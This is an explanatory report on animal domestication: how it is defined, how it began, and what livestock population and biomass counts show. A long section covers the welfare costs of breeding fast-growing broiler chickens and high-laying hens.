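# Domestication: large populations, lost independence, and what this suggests about humans under a more powerful agent

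## What domestication means and how it begins

Domestication is the evolution of a population over many generations in an environment that people have made. Dogs came first, at least 15,000 years ago. Goats, sheep, pigs and cattle followed about 10,000 to 11,000 years ago, and horses and chickens several thousand years after that. *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that humans, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the mass of all mammals on Earth.

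Cattle, sheep and pigs are among the most numerous large animals alive and among the animals with the least control over their own lives. On a typical dairy farm, the farmer decides what a cow eats, where she spends the day, which bull fathers her calves and when she goes to slaughter. Evolutionary biologists usually measure success by number of descendants, and by that measure cattle have done better than almost any wild mammal, though they have done badly if success means running their own lives. It is hard to tell whether the large numbers and the lost independence are linked without first defining domestication, and researchers disagree about how to define it.

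Researchers mostly agree that domestication differs from taming, which changes only a single animal. A hand-reared cheetah may grow up calm around people, but its cubs start out as wary as any others. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe taming as a change in an animal's release of stress hormones near people that its offspring do not inherit. Once the change is heritable, they call it domestication. An animal from a domesticated population, such as a Spanish fighting bull, can also be far from tame.

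Captivity is also different from domestication. Tigers breed readily in zoos, but hardly anyone would call them domesticated. Managers of breeding programmes for endangered species often try to minimise selection to preserve the wild population's genetic variety. Foxes breed on fur farms, yet Lord and colleagues point out that escaped foxes can still thrive in the wild.

### The competing definitions

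Spengler and colleagues tabulated about fifty published definitions of domestication and sorted them by nine conditions. Some definitions require, for instance, that humans benefit, that the breeding be intentional, or that somebody own the animal. The current dispute is mainly about control, mutual benefit and dependence.

The most familiar definition of domestication is human control. In *Pathways to Animal Domestication* (2012), the archaeologist Melinda Zeder traces this definition through several decades of writing that describes humans consciously assuming "mastery" over an animal's movement, feeding and protection. Other versions add control over its breeding, and the definition fits a dairy farm well. The urban ecologist Chris Schell still holds a version of it. In *Dogs. Bedbugs. Corn. They all have this one thing in common* (Brookshire, 2025), he says he sees domestication as "human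 directed", with people selecting the traits they want.

Zeder (2015), in *Core questions in domestication research*, defines domestication as a coevolutionary mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species and in which each evolves in response to the other. One species takes on considerable influence over the other's care and reproduction to secure a steadier supply of something it wants, and the other gains an advantage over its relatives outside the relationship. Neither species has to be human. Some biologists apply the definition to ants that cultivate fungi, and *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* extends it to a fish.

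"Better off" here refers to evolutionary fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, so a species can benefit from a relationship in which most of its members live short and miserable lives. Even by this measure, the benefit is hard to establish. Lord and colleagues note that farming gave people more carbohydrate but also worse teeth and new diseases (measles most likely came from a cattle virus), and that nobody has a clear account of the net effect on human fitness. Some writers even argue that the animals exploited the humans.

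Lord and colleagues propose a definition that requires neither control nor benefit. They define domestication, the process, as evolution in response to an "anthropogenic niche", meaning an environment that human activity creates. A *domestic* population, the end state, cannot sustain itself outside such an environment because, away from people, its deaths exceed its births. They place every self-sustaining population on a five-step scale according to how much human disturbance it tolerates or needs.

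| Step | Where the population thrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obligate recluse | Where human disturbance is absent or negligible | Wolves in northern Canada |
| Human avoider | Where disturbance is rare | Some African wildcats on thinly peopled ranches |
| Human tolerant | Where disturbance is occasional | Coyotes that cross busier areas at night |
| Human exploiter | Where disturbance is constant, though the population would persist without it | Red foxes that live near people |
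| Obligate synanthrope (domestic) | Only where disturbance continues | Dogs, house cats |

A synanthrope is an organism that lives alongside people, and an obligate synanthrope must do so. The last row of the table includes some unexpected organisms, such as house sparrows and bed bugs, which live only in human buildings. Body lice count as domestic because they need clothing, but head lice do not, because Lord and colleagues exclude organisms that live on the human body. Horses, cattle, pigs and honeybees fall outside the category because some of their populations do well without people.

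Lord and colleagues accept these results because they think control and intention do not work as tests of domestication. Between 76 and 83% of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, by the estimate they cite, so most dogs would not count as domestic if domestication required control. Free-living pigs, cats and goats also persist despite organised efforts to cull or sterilise them. They also argue that how people use an animal today is poor evidence of how the relationship started. Rice fields drew the wild ancestors of chickens towards human settlements, and on their account more than 500 years passed before people ate the birds regularly.

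Other researchers have objected to the proposal. The evolutionary biologist Eben Gering told Brookshire that biologists already have the term "obligate synanthrope", and that calling bed bugs domestic would make the existing literature confusing. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Invited reply*, find the scheme too complicated and object that a population's status can change when its surroundings do. Spengler recalls often seeing cats deep in the forests of upstate New York as a child, but coyotes have since returned and the cats have gone. By the logic of the scale, conserving coyotes turned the cats into domestic animals. Their complaint about lice is weaker, because they say Lord and colleagues exclude body lice when the paper includes them. Spengler and colleagues prefer a much broader definition, under which any heritable change that results from interactions with humans is domestication.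 That definition covers garden weeds, birds at a feeder and, by their own account, people.

The objection about cats is correct as a description, but it is less damaging than Spengler and Oliveira suppose. Whether a population can live without people does depend on its surroundings. Lord and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of western honeybees, which now nest in hollow trees as well as in buildings. If the trees disappeared and the bees found no other natural nesting site, they would become dependent on people without having changed themselves.

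A more serious limitation, at least for anyone interested in lost independence, is that the scale is least informative about the animals over which people have the most power. Broiler chickens, which are raised for meat, grow so fast that they reproduce poorly unless someone manages their feed closely. Lord and colleagues conclude that such a population no longer sustains itself in any environment and so has no position of its own on the scale. Pedigree breeds are in a similar situation. Lord, Larson and colleagues explain in *Supporting Information for Evolving around humans* that poodles count as domestic only because dogs in general do.

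### What "loss of autonomy" can mean

Domesticated animals can be said to have lost their autonomy in several senses, and much of the disagreement over how to define domestication is about which of these losses the definition should include. In this report, a *keeper* is the agent that feeds, protects and controls another population.

Lord and colleagues measure the loss of *self-sufficiency*, a population's ability to sustain itself without its keeper. *Reproductive control* is the power to decide which individuals breed, and with whom. *Control of daily life* is the power to decide where an individual goes, what it does and when it dies. Definitions based on human mastery treat the last two as one and tend to assume that a population that loses them also loses self-sufficiency.

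Animals often lose some kinds of independence and keep others. A street dog lives on human refuse, and its population would shrink without people, but it picks its own mates and wanders where it likes. A riding stable horse's owner decides when it leaves the stall and whether it ever breeds, though horses as a population can manage without people. Donkey owners in parts of Africa control the animals' working day, using them to carry loads, but according to *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs*, they do little to manage breeding. The broiler chicken has lost self-sufficiency, choice of mates and freedom of movement. A bed bug has lost only self-sufficiency, and it shows that an animal can depend on people who don't keep it and would be glad to exterminate it.

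The three also require different kinds of evidence. An observer can watch a farm for a year and see who decides which animals mate and when they are let out. Self-sufficiency is about whether a population would survive without its keeper, so a pampered animal might starve within a week even though its species would be fine. Evidence for self-sufficiency usually comes from escaped or abandoned animals, in places that may have fewer predators than the ancestral range had.

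Separating them also lets us apply them to people. Lord and colleagues define domestication so that only nonhuman populations can be domestic, whatever one group of humans does to another. But it still makes sense to ask who decided whether the members of a human population had children, or where they could go.

### How it starts

Zeder distinguished three routes by which animals became domesticated. *The Evolution of Animal Domestication* (Larson and Fuller, 2014) describes the biology of how those routes began.

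On the *commensal* route, animals came to people. Wolves are the standard example. In this account, food waste drew them to hunter-gatherer camps, and the less aggressive wolves, which let people come closer before fleeing, benefited most. But the camps moved, and the wolves around them could still mate with other wolves, which should have erased any difference between them. Larson and Fuller respond by pointing to two modern wolf populations in North America, one that migrates with the caribou it hunts and another that stays in the northern forest. They share territory for part of the year and interbreed to some extent, but remain distinct in their genes and even in coat colour. Wolves that specialised in following people could have stayed distinct in the same way. This comparison shows that the route was possible, but not that wolves took it.

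The *prey* route started with hunting. Sheep, goats and cattle were not drawn to human refuse and had good reason to avoid humans. Bones from the Fertile Crescent show that by about 10,000 years ago people were killing mainly young males and sparing females to breed. At Sha'ar Hagolan in Israel, hunters had severely depleted the local cattle and pigs before anyone domesticated them. Larson and Fuller infer that people were trying to maintain a failing supply of meat and had no plan to control the animals' lives. Each step, from sparing females to guarding a herd to choosing the sires, made sense as a response to scarcity.

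In the *directed* route, people who already knew what a domestic animal was deliberately captured a wild species because they had a use for it. Examples include mink and silver foxes, which people bred for fur (*A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice*). This route has fewer stages than the other two (*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, 2024).

A distinction that goes back to Charles Darwin underlies the three routes. In deliberate or *artificial* selection, a breeder chooses which individuals breed in order to change the next generation. In *unconscious* selection, people favour some animals over others for immediate reasons, "without a thought for altering the breed", in Darwin's words (quoted by Spengler and colleagues). A herder who slaughters a ram that keeps charging him just wants the attacks to stop, but if herders do this for a few hundred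 years, they get calmer sheep. With the wolves, nobody needed to choose, since the bolder animals ate better and presumably left more pups.

Larson and Fuller argue that the earliest domestic animals cannot have come from deliberate selection. That seems right for dogs, because nobody could aim at a kind of animal that did not yet exist. It is less clear how far the argument extends to later species and to crops. Spengler and colleagues report that opinion has moved towards slow, unintended processes since about 2009, though some archaeologists still defend fast, conscious domestication, particularly for plants.

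The routes probably also differed in the order in which animals lost different kinds of independence. Wolves that lived off human camps could come to depend on people long before anyone chose their mates, and even now nobody chooses mates for most dogs. With sheep and goats, people first chose which animals to kill and later took control of breeding, but some populations may have kept the ability to live without people. Fur farmers took control of captured foxes' daily lives and breeding at almost the same time, but the foxes could still survive if they escaped.

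## What population counts show and what they leave out

Many domesticated populations are now very large, whichever route domestication took, though how large depends on the measure. A mouse and a cow each count as one animal, so ecologists often compare groups by *biomass*, the combined weight of all living members. They calculate it by multiplying the number of animals by their average weight.

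*The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon, Ramot and colleagues, 2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals combined. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals weigh about 60 million tonnes, 40 million of it in the sea, according to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025). Pinnock (2025) reports in *New research highlights dramatic decline in global biomass of wild mammals* that humanity's total weight rose from about 50 to 420 million tonnes, mostly because there are nearly seven times as many people, but also because the average body is some 30% heavier. The total weight of domesticated mammals increased about fivefold, and cattle make up two-thirds of the weight of livestock.

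The estimates for people and livestock are much firmer than those for wild animals, because governments count people and farm animals but not wild animals such as shrews. For wild land mammals, the researchers had historical population estimates for only 37 large species, out of about 6,400 known mammal species. They assumed that the populations of smaller species had held steady since 1850, which probably understates the decline. For whales, they used hunting records and population models. Even the present-day estimate for wild land mammals, about 20 million tonnes, could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 38 million. These uncertainties don't change the main comparison, because even if wild mammals weighed twice the estimate, they would still make up only about a tenth of the total weight of mammals.

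The year 1850 is also a late starting point, since people had been killing off large mammals for tens of thousands of years by then. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts the weight of all land mammals 100,000 years ago at about 120 million tonnes. If that is right, livestock have far more than replaced the lost wild mammals, because fertiliser, fossil fuel and high-yielding crops let the land feed several times the weight of mammals it used to carry. But the 120 million tonne figure comes from a single 2008 calculation, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises people who repeat it for largely ignoring its uncertainty.

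Poultry make up about 71% of the total weight of birds. One method puts wild birds at 5 million tonnes and another at 24 million, which would make them 14% or 44% of all bird biomass, so poultry weigh more on either estimate. Wild birds are still more numerous on the usual estimates, which put them at perhaps 200 to 400 billion, compared with about 27 billion chickens. One recent estimate for wild birds is only 50 billion, with enormous error bars.

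### Animals alive and animals killed

Livestock statistics count either the animals alive at one time or the animals slaughtered over a year, and writers often confuse the two. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) publishes both. It calls the first kind "stocks", which Our World in Data's *Number of poultry birds* (2026) defines as the animals present in a country at the time of the count, usually near the start of the year. Faunalytics, an animal-advocacy research group, uses FAO data in its *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) and reports that 87.9 billion land animals were slaughtered in 2024. The Sentience Institute, another research group, estimates that about 31 billion farmed land animals are alive at any one time.

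Both numbers can be right because most farmed animals live for much less than a year. The table compares rounded FAO headcounts from the early 2020s with annual slaughter totals, calculated by multiplying the daily figures in Our World in Data's *How many animals get slaughtered every day* by 365.

| Animal | Alive at one time | Killed in a year | Alive divided by killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 27 billion | 74 billion | 4 to 5 months |
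| Cattle | 1.6 billion | 330 million | nearly 5 years |
| Sheep | 1.3 billion | 620 million | 2 years |
| Goats | 1.1 billion | 510 million | 2 years |
| Pigs | just under 1 billion | 1.4 billion | 8 months |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how long an animal lives. In a population of steady size, the number alive equals the number that die each year multiplied by the average lifespan in years. The estimate is rough because many animals die of other causes before slaughter.

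The FAO's count of about 27 billion chickens alive at one time is one of the most quoted numbers in this subject, and it may be too high by several billion. Farmers typically kill a broiler at around six weeks. If all 74 billion chickens slaughtered each year lived for 42 days, the number alive on an average day would be 74 billion × 42 ÷ 365, or about 8.5 billion. Adding the roughly 8.4 billion laying hens, which live much longer, gives about 17 billion, which is 10 billion below the FAO's count. Backyard birds and slow-growing breeds, which live for months, must account for some of the gap, and errors in national statistics probably account for some of it too. Indonesia's official yearbook, for instance, has listed more live broilers than its slaughter total could support, given that broilers there rarely live past 35 days.

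The yearly total shows how many individuals pass through farms. The headcount is better for comparing the size of populations, or for working out how much time animals spend on farms, since a constant headcount of 27 billion chickens adds up to 27 billion chicken-years each year. If breeders produced a bird that reached the same weight in half the time, farmers could sell as much meat as before with half as many birds alive at any moment. If they sold slightly more, the yearly total would rise even though the headcount had fallen.

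### What evolutionary success means

Writers can mean several things when they call a species successful, and how species rank depends on the meaning. Cattle and chickens look very successful when the measure is number of descendants.

Chickens are by far the most numerous farmed land animal, outnumbering cattle by about 17 to 1. But cattle, which make up 38% of all mammal biomass, outweigh all the world's poultry by roughly 14 to 1. Discussions of domestication hardly ever mention ducks, but people kill 4.2 billion of them a year, more than all the pigs, sheep and cattle combined. Farmed fish might be more numerous than any farmed land animal. The Sentience Institute estimates that between 39 and 216 billion are alive.

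A geneticist would more likely count copies of genes. Selection works on relative frequency, so a version of a gene does well when it becomes commoner than the alternatives. Versions that make chickens grow fast have done very well in this sense, at the expense of versions that don't, and a census of chickens can't register either fact. Headcounts also treat every animal as a separate contribution to the next generation. Farmers kill nearly all broilers before they are old enough to breed, and breeding companies keep separate flocks to produce the next lot. Measured by its own offspring, then, the typical broiler is a complete failure, and the success belongs to a small number of breeding birds. (Geneticists use *effective population size*, often far below the headcount, to capture how narrow such a population really is.)

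Ranking species by geographical spread gives yet another order. Dogs live almost everywhere people do, but so do house mice and brown rats, which people have been trying to get rid of for centuries.

The measure most relevant to dependence is a species' chance of survival. Suppose a species lives in ten separate regions and has a 10% chance of dying out in each over the next century. If the risks are independent, the chance that it disappears everywhere is one in ten billion. If ten herds instead all depend on one keeper, who has a 10% chance of giving them up, the chance of losing every herd is one in ten, whether each herd contains a thousand animals or a hundred million.

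Livestock today are somewhere between these two cases. Billions of people are unlikely to all stop keeping cattle in the same decade. But their decisions do change together when a cheaper substitute arrives, as they did when engines spread and horse numbers fell. Keeping many similar animals close together also makes it easier for one disease to affect many of them at once. Faunalytics reports a clear dip in the number of pigs slaughtered worldwide in 2019 and 2020, which it attributes to an outbreak of swine fever in Asia and the culling that followed. Pig numbers recovered because farmers wanted to rebuild their herds.

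Wild animals also face this kind of risk. In 1850 African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now, and people caused their decline. Over the past two centuries, species that people wanted to keep have been much safer than large species that they didn't. If people disappeared, most large wild mammals would do better. Some horses, pigs and cattle would probably survive, but broilers would die out within a generation or so. A population count reflects how the keeper has behaved so far, and we can't use it to estimate how long that behavior will continue.

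### Harari on numbers and suffering

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gives the best-known statement of the gap between a species' numbers and its members' welfare in *Sapiens* (2014). He accepts that chickens and cattle have done extremely well if success means copies of DNA, but he thinks they are among the most miserable animals that have ever lived. He concludes that a species can flourish collectively while its members suffer. He compares a wild rhinoceros, one of the last of its kind, with a calf fattening in a small crate, and supposes that the rhinoceros has the better life even though its species is failing.

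There is a strong case that reproductive success is no evidence of a good life. Among animals that look after themselves, the two are at least loosely connected, because a starving or lame animal usually leaves fewer young. That connection is weak in species that produce thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die within days, and a keeper can remove it altogether. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* notes that many chickens grow so fast that after six weeks they struggle to stand for long. A wild bird in that state would soon die. A farmed bird has its feed brought to it and is due for slaughter at about that age, so its lameness has very little effect on how many chickens there will be next year.

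The other claim, that domesticated animals are miserable, needs separate evidence about how they live. Population counts can't show whether they suffer or are content. A pet dog in a kind household also belongs to a very successful lineage. How far Harari's description fits farm animals depends largely on how many of them live in intensive conditions. The usual estimate is 74% of farmed land animals, or about 23 billion at any time, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed*. The Sentience Institute, which produced the percentage, warns that it relies heavily on older figures whose method is unclear. Harari's rhinoceros example is even weaker evidence, since he had no measure of how satisfied rhinoceroses are.

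Some defenders of farming reply that these animals would not exist without it. That is an ethical argument that population figures don't settle.

### Early farmers

Harari extends the point to people, and calls the agricultural revolution "history's biggest fraud". He argues that farming allowed many more people to live, but mostly in worse conditions than foragers had. The idea is much older than his book. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, collected regional studies of skeletons from before and after the adoption of farming. Most of the contributors found more signs of infection and poor nutrition among farmers.

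One of the most cited sites is Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize growing within the last thousand years or so. The farmers' skeletons had about 50% more tooth enamel defects than earlier skeletons from the same place. These defects form when illness or hunger interrupts a child's growth. Porous patches on the skull, which researchers read as a sign of anaemia, were about four times as common among the farmers. Estimated life expectancy at birth dropped from 26 years to 19.

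A population can grow even as its death rate rises, because growth depends only on births exceeding deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that a band of foragers has 40 births and 40 deaths a year for every 1,000 people. Farming then raises deaths to 49 but births to 50, because settled mothers can wean their infants earlier on cereal and have the next child sooner. The population would now double about every 700 years.

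The same arithmetic undermines part of the evidence. A growing population has more children, so more of them are buried in its cemetery even if each child's risk of dying stays the same. Some of the apparent fall in life expectancy at Dickson Mounds could therefore reflect higher fertility. James Wood and colleagues made a broader objection in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992). Marks on bone and teeth take time to form, so a child who dies quickly of an infection has none, while one who recovers and lives to forty does. A higher share of marked skeletons might therefore mean that more people were surviving their illnesses. Defenders of the original reading answer that several independent indicators of health worsened together at many sites, which would be strange if health had been improving.

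A more recent study, *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues, 2022), tried to get around the problem by comparing the actual heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Early farmers were on average 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers who came before them. When the researchers also allowed for differences in ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 centimetres, which could plausibly be due to chance.

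Many early farming populations, though probably not all, were likely less healthy than the foragers they replaced, but the size of the difference is uncertain. These people had no keeper choosing their mates or deciding when they died, so a population can grow while its welfare declines, even without a keeper. Welfare can also recover while people continue farming. In the same European skeletons, height relative to prediction rose again through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages.

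## Chickens bred for meat and eggs

The chicken descends mainly from the red junglefowl, a forest bird of South and Southeast Asia that roosts in trees. People have kept chickens for more than 3,000 years, but meat birds that reach two kilograms in five weeks and hens that lay almost every day date only from the last century. The chicken therefore shows the effects of a long period of living near people, followed by a few decades of deliberate selection.

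### From rice fields to the table

Peters, Lebrasseur and colleagues (2022), in *The biocultural origins and dispersal of domestic chickens*, rechecked finds from more than 600 sites in 89 countries. The oldest bones they accept as domestic chicken come from Ban Non Wat, a Neolithic settlement in Thailand, and date to about 1650 to 1250 BCE. More than 95% of the bird bones there belong to junglefowl or chickens, although people had many other birds to hunt, and an unusually large share came from young birds. This suggests that people kept a flock, but it is uncertain because wild and early domestic bones are hard to tell apart. Peters and colleagues rejected earlier claims that the first domestic chickens lived in northern China 8,000 or more years ago or in the Indus Valley before 1900 BCE. The Chinese bones came from pheasants, and the key Indus bones were either misidentified or too large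 for early domestic birds.

Junglefowl already took advantage of sudden gluts of food, such as the seed that falls when a whole stand of bamboo flowers at once. Farmers who grew rain-fed rice and millet cleared forest, left fields fallow and dropped grain all year, which gave the birds food and the thickets they like. Peters and colleagues suggest that steady food removed the disadvantage of laying large clutches, and that crowding around villages worked against cocks that defended a territory. Farmers along the Yangtze grew rice in flooded paddies by 4000 to 3000 BCE, but chickens appeared there only around 1000 BCE. The delay is consistent with dry fields and fallow land drawing the birds in, but this is a correlation based on few excavated sites.

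People seem to have been slow to eat chickens. Best, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Redefining the timing and circumstances of the chicken's introduction to Europe*, radiocarbon dated 23 supposedly early bones from Europe, Turkey and Morocco. Eighteen were younger than the layers they came from, and one bone from Greece, thought to be Bronze Age, came from a bird that died after 1954. The genuinely early chickens in Britain were mostly whole skeletons without butchery marks. They included a hen with a healed broken leg and a cockerel more than two years old. Julius Caesar wrote that the Britons thought it wrong to eat chicken. Best and colleagues conclude that people first valued the birds as exotic animals and began treating them as food only centuries later. They acknowledge that archaeologists may have preferred whole skeletons for dating, which would exaggerate the pattern.

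### How selection changes a flock

In the twentieth century, breeders began to select chickens intensively for production. Fast growth and high egg output conflict, so they developed separate strains for meat and for eggs. As a result, male chicks from egg-laying strains grow too slowly to be worth feeding. EU hatcheries kill about 330 million of these chicks a year, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages*.

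The breeder's equation predicts how far one round of selection will move a trait:

response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between a trait's average among the birds chosen as parents and its average in the whole flock. Heritability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the trait's variation among birds that comes from genetic effects parents pass on. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

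Suppose a flock averages 900 grams at eight weeks, and the breeder keeps the heaviest fifth, which average 1,100 grams, a selection differential of 200 grams. Some of those birds are heavy because of their genes, and others because they hatched from a large egg or got to the feeder first. If heritability is 0.4, a plausible value for body weight in chickens, the next generation averages 900 + 0.4 × 200 = 980 grams. If the breeder keeps choosing parents 200 grams above the average, each generation gains another 80 grams, and the average reaches 1,700 grams after ten rounds. By then the average bird probably outweighs every bird in the original flock, because repeated mating has combined growth-promoting versions of genes that no single ancestor carried together. The prediction becomes less reliable over long periods because selection uses up some of the genetic variation it depends on.

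Chickens respond faster to selection than cattle largely because they have more offspring. The University of Alberta puts the number at about 120 a year for a hen and close to 1,000 for a cock, while a cow may have one calf. A breeder who needs only a few of those chicks as parents can choose the best, which widens the selection differential. Chickens also mature quickly, so breeders can start the next round of selection sooner.

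### Three strains on the same feed

Martin Zuidhof, a poultry scientist at the University of Alberta, and his team measured the result in an experiment published in 2014. They hatched 180 chicks from each of three strains and divided each strain among four pens. Researchers had maintained two of the strains without selection, one since 1957 and the other since 1978, to preserve the meat birds of those years. The third was the 2005 version of the Ross 308, a widely used commercial broiler. All the birds ate as much as they wanted of the same modern feeds.

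| Strain | Average weight at 56 days | Feed eaten per gram gained, to 42 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 905 g | 2.9 g |
| 1978 | 1,808 g | 1.9 g |
| 2005 | 4,202 g | 1.7 g |

The largest breast muscle had also grown by about 80% relative to the body since 1957. The team began the work to counter rumours that farmers give chickens steroids, and the university's Poultry Research Centre paid for it. The birds had the same food, housing and age, so the difference in weight must come from their genes, which is convincing evidence against the rumours.

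The team followed recommendations written for the Ross 308, so the size of the genetic difference on other feed is less certain. The 1957 strain might have fallen less far behind on the feed of its own time. In earlier experiments, Gerald Havenstein and colleagues raised old and new strains on both old and new feeds, and attributed 85 to 90% of the improvement to genetics. The figures for feed eaten are less reliable, because they include a good deal of feed that the 1957 birds spilled.

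An increase from 905 to 4,202 grams in 48 years is a little over 3% a year, compounded. If breeders produced about one generation a year and heritability was 0.4, the breeder's equation implies that the parents were on average only about 8% heavier than their flock. Breeders could therefore achieve this increase without exceptionally large birds, by choosing modestly heavier parents in nearly every generation.

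### What else changed

A breeder who selects for one trait usually changes others, because many genes affect several parts of the body. Geneticists measure this overlap between two traits with a *genetic correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1. They measure changes in genetic standard deviations, a unit based on how much birds differ because of their genes. When selection changes one trait, the other changes by the same number of units multiplied by the correlation. If growth rises by ten units and its correlation with leg deformity is 0.2, the tendency to leg deformity rises by two units. The average bird then inherits about as much risk as the worst 2 or 3% of the original flock. Even a weak correlation can do a lot of damage if selection continues for long enough and nobody selects against the side effect.

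Some of the side effects in meat birds are mechanical. Zuidhof's 1957 chickens stood upright with their necks extended, while the 2005 birds stood with their legs wider apart and their heads drawn back, probably to balance the heavy breast. Toby Knowles and colleagues scored the walking of about 51,000 British broilers for *Leg disorders in broiler chickens* (2008). At an average age of 40 days, nearly 28% walked poorly and about 3% could hardly walk, even though farmers had already culled many of the worst cases. The strain of bird, feeding and hours of darkness all affected the scores, so breeding isn't responsible for the whole 28%.

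Fast growth also strains the heart. In all three of Zuidhof's strains, the heart grew more slowly than the rest of the body, so heavier birds had smaller hearts for their size. A rapidly growing broiler needs a lot of oxygen, and its heart must force more blood through lungs that have not grown in proportion. In some birds the right side of the heart fails and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. Maxwell and Robertson estimated from an international survey in 1996 that it affected nearly 5% of broilers. Other broilers die suddenly of heart failure while apparently healthy.

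A junglefowl hen lays perhaps a dozen eggs a year, and a commercial laying hen lays more than 300. Each shell contains about 2 grams of calcium, so in a year a commercial hen puts roughly thirty times as much calcium into shells as her skeleton contains. Most of it comes from her feed, but she draws some from her bones. Many hens break the keel, the ridge of breastbone that anchors the flight muscles. For *Keel bone fractures in Danish laying hens* (2021), Ida Thøfner and colleagues examined nearly 4,800 hens from 40 flocks and found fractures in at least half the hens in every flock, and in all the hens in some flocks.

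Falls and collisions with perches also break keels, so high numbers alone don't show that breeding is responsible. Beryl Eusemann and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage in Laying Hens* (2020). They studied 200 hens from a high-laying and a low-laying strain, some of which received an implant that stopped them from laying. The hens that did not lay had a lower risk of fracture, and the high-laying strain had a higher risk than the low-laying one. This is good evidence that breeding for egg production contributes to broken keels, though it doesn't show how many would break without it.

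### Parents that cannot eat freely

Farmers slaughter broilers before the birds can breed, but the parents carry the same genes for appetite and growth and must live for more than a year. Zuidhof's growth curves imply that a 2005 broiler left to eat freely would eventually weigh about 7 kilograms, three times as much as a bird of the 1957 strain. Hens that approach such weights often go lame or die early. They also lay badly, because several yolks mature at once and produce double-yolked or poorly shelled eggs that rarely hatch.

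Farmers prevent this by rationing the parents' feed. Ingrid de Jong and Daniel Guémené report in *Major welfare issues in broiler breeders* (2011) that young breeding birds get only about a quarter to a third of what they would eat by choice. Adults get more, though still less than they want. The birds finish their daily feed quickly and then pace, peck at objects and drink too much, which researchers interpret as signs of hunger. Breeding has given these birds an appetite that even a kind farmer can't easily satisfy while keeping them healthy and fertile.

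One partial solution is to breed from hens with a dwarfing gene, which stay small and need much less feed rationing. The gene is recessive and sits on a sex chromosome, so when these hens mate with a normal cock, their chicks include full-sized males. Breeding companies use such hens for some of their slower-growing crosses.

### The breeding companies' reply

Breeding companies say they stopped selecting for growth alone long ago. They rank birds by a *selection index*, a weighted sum of scores for many traits. If leg health counts for enough, a bird of ordinary size with sound legs outranks a heavy one with bent legs. According to Pravda.ru's *Курицы в тесноте или удар по генетике*, EFFAB, the association of European animal breeders, argues that health and welfare are central to its breeding code and that genetic progress has improved both welfare and productivity. EFFAB also warns that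 limits on breeds could raise emissions, because less efficient birds need more feed.

Dagmar Kapell and colleagues, several of them employees of the company that breeds the Ross 308, analysed its records in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines* (2012). Leg deformities had become less common in all three lines they examined, while growth continued to improve. Higher body weight was genetically correlated with more leg problems, but mostly weakly. Breeders can therefore improve both traits at once, although each additional trait they select for slows progress in the others.

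However, these are the company's own data on its breeding stock, and a decline from a bad starting point can still leave many lame birds on farms. Comparing today's fast-growing birds with slower ones is more informative. *Slow-growing broilers are healthier and express more behavioural indicators of positive welfare* (Annie Rayner and colleagues, 2020) does this on commercial farms. The fast-growing breed had the highest mortality, the poorest walking and the most skin sores on feet and legs, and it played and scratched the ground less. One of the slower breeds lived at the same planned density as the fast one, so crowding doesn't explain the difference between those two.

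Stephanie Torrey and colleagues at the University of Guelph raised 16 strains of chicken under the same conditions for *In pursuit of a better broiler* (2021). Faster growth generally went with less activity and more muscle damage, but no strain did best on every measure, so slower growth doesn't guarantee good health. More recently, researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark concluded that fast growth impaired walking, according to The Journal's *Fast-growing chickens are widely farmed in Ireland*.

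The main objection to slower breeds is cost. The chair of the Irish farmers' poultry committee told The Journal that a slower bird takes 56 days or more to reach slaughter weight, compared with 38 to 42 for a conventional one. If farmers switched to slower breeds and people ate the same amount of chicken from birds of the same weight, about 40% more broilers would be alive at any moment. The switch would improve the average bird's life and also make the species look more successful if judged by its numbers.

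### European rules and court cases

The English version of a long-standing European rule on breeding allows people to keep farm animals only if the animals' inherited makeup or physical traits give reasonable grounds to expect no harm to their health or welfare. The Humane League UK, a campaign group, argued that the government's policy of permitting fast-growing meat chickens broke this rule. The Court of Appeal rejected its appeal in December 2024, but corrected the High Court's narrower reading of the rule. EIN Presswire's *Judgment given in the case of The Humane League UK* (2024), a press release from lawyers who supported the challenge, predicts that farmers may now find it difficult to keep such birds lawfully. Fast-growing breeds still make up more than 90% of the roughly 1.1 billion chickens Britain raises for meat each year, according to Collis's *More than 300 rally to stop UK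 schools and hospitals from buying*.

Norway has gone furthest in practice. In January 2026, its meat industry voluntarily pledged to phase out fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. About 60% of the country's chickens belonged to such breeds at the time, according to campaigners cited in Plant Based News' *Norway Makes 'Historic' Decision To Phase Out Fast-Growing 'Frankenchickens'*.

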